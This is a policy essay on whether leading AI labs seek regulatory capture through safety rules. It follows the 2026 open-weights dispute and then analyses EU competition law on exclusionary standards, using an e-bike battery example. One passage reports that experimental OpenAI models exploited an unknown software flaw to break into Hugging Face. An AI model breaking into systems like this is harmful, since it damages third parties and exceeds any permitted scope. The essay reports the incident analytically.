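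Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The legal risk is real, since subscribers have already sued several labs in Buist v. Anthropic over an alleged agreement to slow down (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That case is not about standards excluding developers.

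SAFA may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts whether AI companies should get special treatment if they agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted the antitrust agencies to give guidance. One thought a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another, who also opposed an exemption, pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

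## Are leading labs using safety rules to protect their market position?

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He says the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture-capital firm that backs technology start-ups, and such firms do better when newcomers can challenge the leaders.

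Leading labs can be using safety rules to protect their market position even if they are honest about the dangers. Closed labs lose sales when customers switch to open-weight models. They also know more than officials about what the newest models can do, so officials rely on them to describe the danger. The labs recommend the tests and controls they already use because they believe in them. If a legislature makes these compulsory, the labs carry on much as before, while their competitors face new costs and delays or can't publish their weights.

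Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for abuse through regulatory capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. A lab that profits from a rule the public needs does not meet this definition. Metcalf does not show that anyone has captured the field yet.

### The July 2026 dispute over open models

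Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its competitors, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing them without a licence.

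TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's most powerful model, a technique called distillation, to steal that model's abilities.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies asked Washington in an open letter to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates other dangers.

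The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included open-weight developers such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic did not sign, but Google, OpenAI and Amazon did over the first weekend. *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (State of AI, 2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor.

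Sacks went further than the letter. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that treating Chinese models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He cited two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, that had built on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. He also said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

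Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or hostile governments. It would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but he said that had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

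The government did not act quickly. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reported that it had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, which an official committee had approved adding to the Entity List the year before. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating over Chinese models in August.

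### What closed labs gain, and whom their proposals exempt

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, which sells chips, benefits when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it does not release. Investors valued Anthropic at $965bn in May 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a lot of money at stake.

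The estimates of enterprise spending given earlier suggest how much closed labs could gain from a ban on Chinese models. Open models handle about 19% of the tokens that American enterprises use, and Chinese models take 89% of the spending on open models. Suppose that Chinese models also handle 89% of the open models' tokens, and that a ban moved all of this work to closed models at their average price. The closed models' enterprise revenue would then rise by

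(0.19 × 0.89) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 21%.

The gain would be much smaller in practice, because closed models cost about five times as much per token and many customers would switch to American open models or use less AI. But even if only a quarter of the work moved to closed models, revenue would rise by about 5%, which is still a strong commercial motive.

Amodei did not ask for a ban, though, and closed labs have not all taken the same side. Google and OpenAI signed the letter despite selling mostly closed models. They gave up little by signing, since the letter committed nobody to anything and both companies publish some open weights themselves. OpenAI had also been warning officials about open models shortly before it signed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI wanted openness within a "national framework" but had not explained how that would work.

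Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic's proposals spare small companies. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries hard to favour smaller competitors and to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. The state laws on frontier AI support his claim, since their expensive duties start at $500m in revenue.

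Critics sometimes ignore these exemptions. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, objects that a ten-person start-up could not cope with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. But the plan he criticises, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), requires testing only above a threshold of computing power. If that threshold were the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws, the start-up would have to spend about $140m on computing before the rule applied to it.

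The exemptions are less helpful to a developer that is catching up with the leaders, because a threshold based on computing power stops protecting a company at about the point where its models can take customers from Anthropic. Amodei's plan would also let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails the government's tests. Because an open-weight developer can't recall copies, officials may demand more proof of safety before they let it release the weights. So the exemptions largely address complaints about compliance costs but do little about the complaint that safety rules obstruct open releases.

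Amodei replies that the danger of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". That is fair in principle, but whether it is fair in practice depends on who writes the tests and whether the tests measure marginal risk.

Anthropic's commercial and safety aims overlap most on distillation. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. If the United States stopped it, their models would fall further behind. With or without an exemption for small firms, that might delay dangerous abilities and would make those models weaker substitutes for Claude.

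The two sides are closer on distillation than the argument in July suggested. The letter's signatories defended it as a normal technique but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying, and Amodei said he wanted the same. They differ on how broad that action should be. Supporters of open models fear that if officials treat distillation as theft, developers who built their models independently will also come under suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that critics also consider Anthropic poorly placed to accuse others of copying, because it paid $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

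### Are the labs exaggerating the danger?

If the danger is imaginary, self-interest is a much more likely explanation for the labs' proposals. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Miller finds it convenient that acting on Amodei's fears would harm Anthropic's competitors.

Some of the evidence of danger comes from people with no reason to help closed labs. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face signed the letter defending open models, so it had nothing to gain from making AI look dangerous. The incident shows that very capable models can do serious damage, but it involved a closed lab's models, so it provides little evidence about whether publishing weights makes this worse.

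Government tests of Kimi K3 were more reassuring. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested its hacking abilities and found them significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A model that scores near the top on general benchmarks may therefore be less dangerous than its ranking suggests. The result supports Amodei's view that models should be judged by testing, and weakens the case for treating all advanced Chinese models as a threat.

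The remaining disagreement is about whether powerful open models help attackers or defenders more. The letter's signatories expected defenders to benefit more. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Each side's prediction suits its business. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, judged Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

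The labs' warnings can also distort policy even when they are true. The AI Now Institute, a research group that sells no models, argues that governments' interest in catastrophic risk brought them closer to the industry. Most of the resulting efforts were voluntary and led by companies. Companies such as Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, helped set the standards that the British and American institutes used. On this view, labs gain influence by supplying the expertise.

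In June 2026 the White House pointed out a security vulnerability, which Anthropic argued was less serious than the government thought. The government then imposed export controls that forced the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's revenue had been running at about $47bn a year in May, or $0.9bn a week. The order covered only two models, so the company presumably lost well under $0.9bn a week, but the penalty was still heavy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic had captured its regulator.

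The episode does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, because a company might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while playing down those of its own products. But Amodei still asked for compulsory testing in late July, a few weeks after he saw how much an official decision could hurt Anthropic.

Willison, an independent software developer, thought it reasonable for supporters of open models to fear restrictions after the order on Fable. If officials can take a leading lab's best product off the market over a disputed flaw, a start-up with few lawyers has even more reason to worry. Amodei's June plan would limit the blocking power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also calls for protection against political favouritism, but doesn't say in detail how that would work.

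### Do the labs want strict rules or weak ones?

If Stigler's theory fits AI, the leading labs should be asking for strict regulation. They have called for regulation in general but have often opposed specific proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which had no licensing scheme. Google and Meta also objected to the bill.

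Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be narrowed, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not endorse it. Amodei now says he has mixed feelings about the bill. He says that nobody knew in 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the most important risks. His competitors could object to his own proposals in 2026 on the same grounds, though Amodei argues that the risks are now much clearer.

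The two companies also disagreed about SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI asked California's governor to let developers meet state requirements by following EU or federal arrangements. Anthropic endorsed the bill and later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. In Massachusetts in 2026, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision.

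OpenAI's record since 2024 suggests that it wants light rules, which would do little to keep competitors out. Anthropic's record fits the capture argument better, because it has repeatedly supported strict duties. Those duties fall on Anthropic too, but testing every six months would be easier for a lab that already has a large safety team than for one that has to build one.

Research on industry influence has found more evidence of pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked the experts which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and showed them a list of ways companies might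 influence policy.

Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry would get weak regulation or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted this was happening. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence they mentioned most often (15 interviews). It includes deciding which risks people discuss and offering a company's own practices as the default standard. Direct advocacy came second, with 13 interviews.

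A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, because it then has little more to spend while its competitors have to reach the same level. This explanation fits the critics' case and could explain support for a law like SB 53, which made publishing safety frameworks compulsory after the leading labs had already begun doing so.

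The interviews record informed opinion from early 2024, and one of the experts' reasons no longer holds. An executive at an American think tank said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet succeeded commercially. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65bn a year, so it now has a market position worth protecting.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, including setting standards in a consortium that leaves out other interested groups. It reports 249 instances of these in 100 news articles published between 2023 and 2025. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. A lab that wanted strict rules to exclude its competitors would be unlikely to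 make these arguments against regulation.

The counts are a rough guide at best. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection that experts had assembled on capture. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 articles they identified no mechanism in common, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results can't show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation.

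Some of those who accuse the labs of regulatory capture have also spent heavily to influence policy. Birhane and colleagues note that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped set up a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and the open-weight developer Mistral, so it benefits from light regulation through both companies. Wei and colleagues cite the firm as an example of a company whose accusations of capture seem self-serving.

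A company can also benefit from rules it never asked for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulatory capture need not be corrupt, and that large technology companies have often used existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. A lab that opposes a bill may therefore still benefit from it, since a company with a large legal department may be the first to learn how to use the law.

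### Computing costs and concentration

Responding to the charge that regulation concentrates the market, Amodei wrote in August that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run. He thought open models were only a partial remedy, since they need computing power too. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A compliance bill of $10m would add only 1% to the cost of a $1bn run.

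Computing costs seem to explain why so few companies reach the frontier, but safety rules could still weaken competition among those that remain. In a textbook model where N identical firms choose how much to produce, and a 1% price rise reduces sales by 1%, the profit margin is 1/N of the price. If computing costs cut the number of firms from 100 to four, the margin rises from 1% to 25%. If a safety rule then excludes one of those four, the margin rises by about another eight percentage points, to 33%.

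Open-weight developers have also shown that computing costs are a lower barrier than they seem. Moonshot's models came close to the leading ones despite American limits on chip sales to China. Amodei attributes much of this kind of progress to distillation. If he is correct, rules about distillation and Chinese models matter more to competition than ordinary compliance costs, because they affect one of the few ways to compete with less computing power.

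Sacks is more worried about delay than about the cost of compliance. He calls Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the US state driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He predicts that models will wait for approval while China, which will not accept the same limits, moves ahead. Amodei's plan would let several private organisations run the tests under government inspection, which might shorten the queues if enough of them qualify.

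Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, answers Sacks by pointing to industries that remain competitive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there has long faced more regulation than an AI lab. Kahn accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Restaurants are a weak comparison, because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is a closer comparison. It is fairly concentrated, but Kahn thinks regulation is not the main reason.

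Sacks would prefer to discipline AI companies through product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A developer would need no permission to release a model but would have to pay if the model caused harm. This would avoid queues for approval. The EU's stricter liability rules start on 9 December 2026. But liability deters only companies that can pay. A start-up with $5m in the bank would lose the same $5m whether it caused $5m of damage or $5bn. Open-weight developers would also want to know whether they had to pay for harm done by someone else's modified copy.

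### How to tell capture from sincere advocacy that pays

A lab may ask for the same law whether it fears its competitors' models or only wants to stop them. Evidence of a financial motive can't show which is true, because the lab would have that motive either way. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the policy harms the public interest and that the lab helped bring it about.

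The best evidence of a lab's motives would be its choice between two rules that offer the same protection. Suppose an open-weight model can find flaws in widely used software, and delaying its release by three months would give maintainers time to fix them. A lab that cared only about safety should accept the delay. If it insisted on a permanent ban and could not explain what further danger the ban would prevent, its motive would more likely be commercial. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models counts in his favour, because he admitted that the ban would protect his company.

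Anthropic has also worked with the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If the work succeeds, it will remove one of the main objections to open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's own products. A company that used safety purely as a pretext would have little reason to pay for such research, although the research may cost little compared with the goodwill it earns.

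If tests like the joint British and American one cleared an open model of biological and other severe risks, labs' reactions would also be evidence of their motives. A lab sincerely concerned about safety would drop its objections to that model, while one protecting its sales would look for a new objection.

On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading labs, along with Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. If only the leading labs slowed down, open-weight developers a few months behind would soon catch up, and the leaders would lose money. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone might instead let the leaders keep their advantage for longer. The petition is therefore better evidence of sincerity if the signatories would accept limits on their own companies before their competitors have to.

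Private documents could be better evidence of labs' motives than public statements. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. The amendments that a lab's lobbyists request would show whether they were trying to improve safety, reduce the lab's costs or make the rule harder for competitors to meet. A lab's internal forecasts of how many customers it would gain from a rule would be even stronger evidence.

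Little of this material is public, and people have partly relied on rumour instead. In August the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management signed the July letter, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Even if Amodei did say it, the prediction would not show that he planned to use regulation to achieve it.

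## When does EU competition law prohibit a standard that excludes competitors?

Firms can break EU competition law with a standard that excludes competitors, even if they wrote it to make products safer. Evidence that they meant to exclude a competitor helps prove a case but is not essential. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to firms that act together, and Article 102 to firms with a dominant position in a market. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking either article.

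Chapter 7 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explains how Article 101 applies to standards (paragraphs 436 to 489 in the Spanish edition, Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2023). Firms have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, so they rely heavily on the guidelines, even though the guidelines do not bind the EU courts.

In a hypothetical market, five firms make 80% of the electric-bike batteries sold in the EU, and they write a fire-safety standard that requires a steel case. A newcomer has developed a cheaper resin case that resists fire equally well, but its batteries cannot meet the standard.

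### Which standards Article 101 covers

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms, and looser forms of coordination, if they may affect trade between EU countries and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101 does not apply to a firm that writes a safety policy on its own, even if competitors later copy the policy independently, because the firms have not agreed on anything. The five battery makers, however, have made an agreement. Setting up a separate organisation to issue the standard would not take them outside Article 101, because the organisation's rules would count as a decision by an association of firms.

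The European Commission's broad definition of standards covers technical specifications agreed by a consortium or forum, those of official standards bodies, and the conditions for using a quality mark (paragraph 436). Chapter 7 does not cover technical standards that form part of the exercise of public powers. Recognised European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, are still subject to competition law to the extent that they count as firms or associations of firms (paragraph 437).

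The Commission starts from the view that standards usually increase competition and lower costs (paragraph 439). It sees a danger when competitors use standard-setting meetings to coordinate prices, when a standard shuts out new technology, or when some firms cannot get effective access to the standard (paragraphs 441 to 444). Harm can also occur outside the market for the product itself, in competition between technologies, between standards bodies, or between firms that test and certify products (paragraph 438). For example, if the battery makers accepted certificates from only one laboratory, other laboratories might have a complaint even if every battery maker passed.

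### When a standard restricts competition by object

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The Commission looks at the agreement's terms, its aims and its legal and economic context (paragraph 413). According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main developments in competition law and policy 2023 European Union* (2024), Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, described the analysis in two steps. An authority first considers whether reliable experience shows that agreements of this kind usually harm competition, then makes a "basic reality check" for circumstances that cast doubt on the harm.

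For most safety standards, the analysis would stop at the first step, because experience suggests that they usually help buyers. The exception in section 7.3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines is a standard that is "part of a broader restrictive agreement aimed at excluding actual or potential competitors" (paragraph 446). The Commission gives two examples. In one, a national association of manufacturers sets a standard and pressures other firms not to sell products that do not comply. In the other, the makers of an established product collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard.

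The steel-case standard is therefore not a restriction by object merely because the newcomer cannot meet it. It would probably become one if the five makers also threatened to stop supplying shops that sold resin batteries. Meeting minutes showing that they agreed to keep resin out because it was cheaper would be nearly as damaging to their case. This would apply even if the newcomer had never sold a battery, because restrictions by object include the exclusion of potential competitors.

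If the five makers also make a binding agreement to produce only batteries that meet the standard, they give up the option of competing with a different design. The Commission warns that such an agreement may be a restriction by object (paragraph 464).

Firms accused of a restriction by object can argue that their agreement benefits competition. In its chapter on information exchange, the Commission accepts this argument only if the firms demonstrate benefits that result specifically from the exchange and are large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about the harm (paragraph 419). If the same approach applies to standards, a real safety benefit would oblige the authority to analyse the agreement's effects, but would not by itself make the agreement lawful.

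### How the Commission judges a standard's effects

A standard that does not restrict competition by object may still restrict it by effect. To assess this, the authority compares the market with what it would have been like without the agreement. The agreement restricts competition by effect only if it is likely to have an appreciable negative impact on something that matters to buyers, such as price, quality, variety or innovation (paragraph 421, on information exchange). Firms without market power cannot cause such an effect through a standard, and harm is very unlikely where several voluntary standards compete (paragraph 448).

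Under the European Commission's safe harbour, a standard will generally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone has effective access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (paragraph 451). A standard outside the safe harbour is not presumed unlawful (paragraph 450). Those who wrote it have to assess its likely effects, and section 7.3.3.2 lists the factors they should consider.

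**Freedom to depart from the standard.** The risk is lower if members can still develop other standards and sell products that do not comply, and if the standard covers only minor features of the product (paragraph 464). However, members who are formally free to depart from a standard may still find few buyers if they do. For example, if insurers refuse to cover shops that stock batteries without the certificate, every maker can still produce resin cases, but few shops will buy them. The Commission recognises that most of an industry may follow a standard that has no legal force (a "de facto standard"), but it discusses this under Article 101(3), not under this factor.

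A standard is likely to harm competition if some firms cannot obtain the specification, or any patent rights they need to apply it, or can obtain them only on discriminatory or excessive terms (paragraph 465). Limited access may do no harm if competing standards exist or if products that follow no standard compete effectively.

Publishing a standard free of charge does not help a newcomer whose product cannot meet it. The Commission gives an example (paragraph 487) in which most competitors in an industry help to write a safety standard. A new entrant's product performs equally well, as the standards body's own technical committee recognises, but the specifications are written, without objective justification, so that the product cannot comply. The Commission concludes that the standard is likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

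The newcomer's situation matches this example almost exactly, but only because its resin case is as safe as a steel one. If resin caught fire twice as often, the five makers would have an objective reason to require steel. The example gives little guidance on the hardest disputes, which will be about products that are safer in one way and less safe in another. It also concerns a product that cannot comply at all, so it doesn't show what a small firm should do about a standard that it could technically meet but cannot afford to.

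Preventing firms from influencing the choice of a standard is likely to restrict competition (paragraph 467). Equal access to the standard-setting process matters more when the standard will affect more of the market (paragraph 469). Participation should also be open during preparatory work, such as in special interest groups within the standards body, so that founders cannot settle everything privately and then invite competitors to a formal vote.

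Limited participation may nevertheless be lawful in at least three situations (paragraph 470):

- several standards and standards bodies compete with each other
- the participants could not have adopted the standard, or would have been unlikely to, without limiting their number
- the limit is temporary and helps the work to progress quickly, and all competitors have an opportunity to be involved at major milestones

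Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), a law firm, said the 2023 revision gave firms more flexibility to restrict participation. That flexibility depends heavily on when the firms consult those they left out. Suppose the five battery makers work alone from January to June, then invite every other maker to comment in July, before they choose a material for the case. They would have a good argument under the third exception. If they instead chose steel in June and asked for comments on the wording in July, the newcomer would have missed the milestone that mattered to it, the choice of material.

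Any small group can claim the second exception by saying that a larger one would have failed to agree, but this is harder to prove. The claim is more convincing if a larger group has tried and failed, or if the founders can point to the delay that each extra member would have caused. Even then, it would help the founders to keep outsiders informed and consult them, perhaps through a representative of all small firms, because the Commission thinks this can remove or reduce the harm (paragraph 471).

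The relevant market share is that of the products based on the standard. If it is too early to know how widely the industry will adopt the standard, the Commission may use the shares of the firms that wrote it as an approximation (paragraph 472). In the battery market this would be 80%. A high share is not decisive, because a standard is often more useful when more firms follow it. An 80% share would be an advantage for a standard on charging plugs, since riders could charge their bikes almost anywhere, but it makes the steel rule more harmful to a newcomer with a resin case.

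A standard that clearly discriminates against actual or potential members may restrict competition (paragraph 473). For example, the Commission says a standards body could keep out better technology by excluding companies that develop technology but do not make products. A rule that applied equally to everyone but happened to suit the founders would be harder to challenge as discriminatory.

The Commission does not give these factors fixed weights. A closed committee does little harm if buyers are just as happy with another standard. An open committee may still exclude someone if it sets a strict standard that every buyer insists on, but outsiders have at least had the chance to object. The five battery makers are in a weak position because they have most of the market, kept the newcomer out of the decision, and cannot explain why the case must be steel.

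### When benefits outweigh the restriction

A standard that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). It must bring efficiencies, such as better products or technical progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to achieving those efficiencies. The standard must not allow the firms that agreed to it to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

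Safety can count as an efficiency, because the European Commission accepts that quality and safety standards may help consumers choose and may improve product quality (paragraph 475). The Commission also says that the information needed to apply a standard must be available to firms that want to enter the market (paragraph 476). A secret safety standard would therefore have trouble meeting the first condition, even if it prevented accidents.

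Suppose the steel rule saves buyers €6m a year by preventing 300 fires that would each have caused €20,000 of damage to the bike owner's property. The rule also keeps out the cheaper resin batteries, which raises the price of each battery by €4 and costs buyers €4m a year on sales of a million batteries. Buyers are €2m better off, so they seem to have received a fair share. If the price rose by €7 instead, they would be €1m worse off and the standard would fail.

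The result is less clear if the fires mostly damage other people's property. The Commission's general 2004 guidelines on Article 101(3) count benefits to consumers of the products concerned. For environmental agreements, the Commission has since accepted some wider benefits to society, provided that the buyers are among those who gain. Safety standards often protect bystanders at the expense of customers, so firms that rely on benefits to bystanders would face more uncertainty than firms whose standard protects their own customers.

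In paragraph 485, the Commission presumes that consumers benefit from standards that make products work together or help new products compete with existing ones. Those who set a standard that does neither, such as the battery makers, have to show that consumers benefit.

The steel rule is more likely to fail the indispensability condition than any other. A standard should cover no more than it needs to achieve its aim, and the Commission notes that technology-neutral standards can sometimes bring larger gains (paragraph 482). The five makers could instead have required cases to contain a fire for ten minutes, whatever their material. If that would have prevented the same 300 fires, the only additional effect of requiring steel was to exclude the newcomer.

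The Commission applies the same test to how firms write and enforce a standard. Participation should generally be open unless open participation would cause significant inefficiencies, such as long delays, and firms that limit it must remove or reduce the resulting harm (paragraph 481). An agreement that makes a standard compulsory for the whole industry is in principle not indispensable (paragraph 483). Giving one body the exclusive right to test products may also restrict competition. Firms can justify temporary exclusivity, for instance to let the body recover large start-up costs, but its fee should be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of the tests (paragraph 484).

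The last condition concerns how much competition remains. Market share is relevant but not decisive by itself, except where a standard has become a de facto industry standard. In that case, competition may disappear if outsiders cannot get effective access to the standard (paragraph 486). If it does, the agreement is prohibited even if the standard reduces fires, because a large benefit under one condition cannot make up for failing another.

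### Dominant firms and Article 102

Article 102 can apply without any agreement. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on unlawful exclusion of competitors by dominant firms, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, and it has withdrawn the enforcement guidance it had used since 2009. The new *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) do not bind national courts, and the EU courts may interpret the law differently (paragraph 8). White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes the 2024 draft as significantly more reliant on presumptions than the final version. The final version has no special test for standards, so the general test usually applies.

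A firm is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally evidence of dominance, which is generally unlikely below 40% (paragraph 24). The European Commission treats high shares more cautiously in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because those shares may not last (paragraph 27).

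Several firms can also be dominant together. Suppose the three largest battery makers have shares of 30%, 20% and 15%. None of them is likely to be dominant alone, but a combined share above 50% suggests dominance if they act on the market as a single entity. Cooperation agreements, joint ventures and shared directors can link firms in this way (paragraph 46). The firms can still compete with each other to some extent (paragraph 42), but the link must allow them to adopt a common policy. Agreeing on a fire test while competing hard on price and design would probably not be enough. A joint body that decided which batteries shops could sell would come much closer to meeting that requirement.

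Dominance is lawful, but a dominant firm breaks Article 102 if its conduct departs from "competition on the merits", meaning normal competition through better or cheaper products, and is capable of excluding competitors (paragraph 59). Favouring itself over its competitors may count as a departure (paragraph 74). An authority does not have to prove intent (paragraph 55), although evidence of it can support a case. The risk of exclusion must be more than hypothetical, but the authority can act before any competitor has left the market (paragraph 82). A standard that is only ever planned is not an abuse.

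Article 102 can protect competitors that are less efficient than the dominant firm. In some markets a newcomer needs time to gain customers and experience, and conduct that blocks it early may keep it from ever becoming a serious rival (paragraphs 94 to 96). This matters for standards with high fixed costs, because a small firm spreads the cost of a test over fewer sales and will look inefficient for that reason alone.

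A dominant firm can exclude competitors by controlling something they need in order to comply with a standard. Suppose a battery maker with 60% of the market runs the only laboratory that can certify batteries. If it built the laboratory to serve other firms but makes its competitors wait nine months for a test, the Commission may treat the delay as an unlawful restriction of access (paragraph 182). If it built the laboratory solely for its own use and never admits outsiders, the law more strongly protects its freedom to refuse them. A competitor must generally show that it cannot do without the laboratory and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor (paragraphs 183 to 188). The claim would normally fail if an independent laboratory offered the same test for slightly more money.

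The dominant firm can defend its conduct by showing that it is objectively necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim, or that it produces efficiencies that make up for the harm (paragraph 66). Safety could support either defence. The efficiency defence has much the same requirements as Article 101(3), so a standard that excludes equally safe products for no good reason would be hard to defend under either article.

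Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs enforcement, the authority or private claimant must prove the infringement. Firms that rely on Article 101(3) must then prove that they meet its conditions.

| Issue | Who must prove it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction by object | Authority or claimant | The agreement is harmful by its nature, given its terms, aims and context |
| Restriction by effect | Authority or claimant | Appreciable harm to competition, actual or likely, compared with having no agreement |
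| Article 101(3) | The firms | All four conditions |
| Abuse of dominance | Authority or claimant | Dominance, a departure from competition on the merits, and the capability to exclude |
| Justification under Article 102 | The dominant firm | Objective necessity, or efficiencies that make up for the harm |

A newcomer that brings its own case would therefore have to collect evidence about the market before the five makers had to justify the steel rule. A small firm is often better off complaining to the Commission, because the Commission can demand internal documents. But the Commission does not have to investigate every complaint.

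### Why lobbying and legislation mostly fall outside both articles

Much of the exclusion that critics of AI safety rules fear would come from laws, and competition law does little to prevent it. Articles 101 and 102 apply to what firms choose to do. Neither applies if a law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, as the Court of Justice stated in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997). The European Commission gives the same rule for Article 102 in a footnote to paragraph 12.

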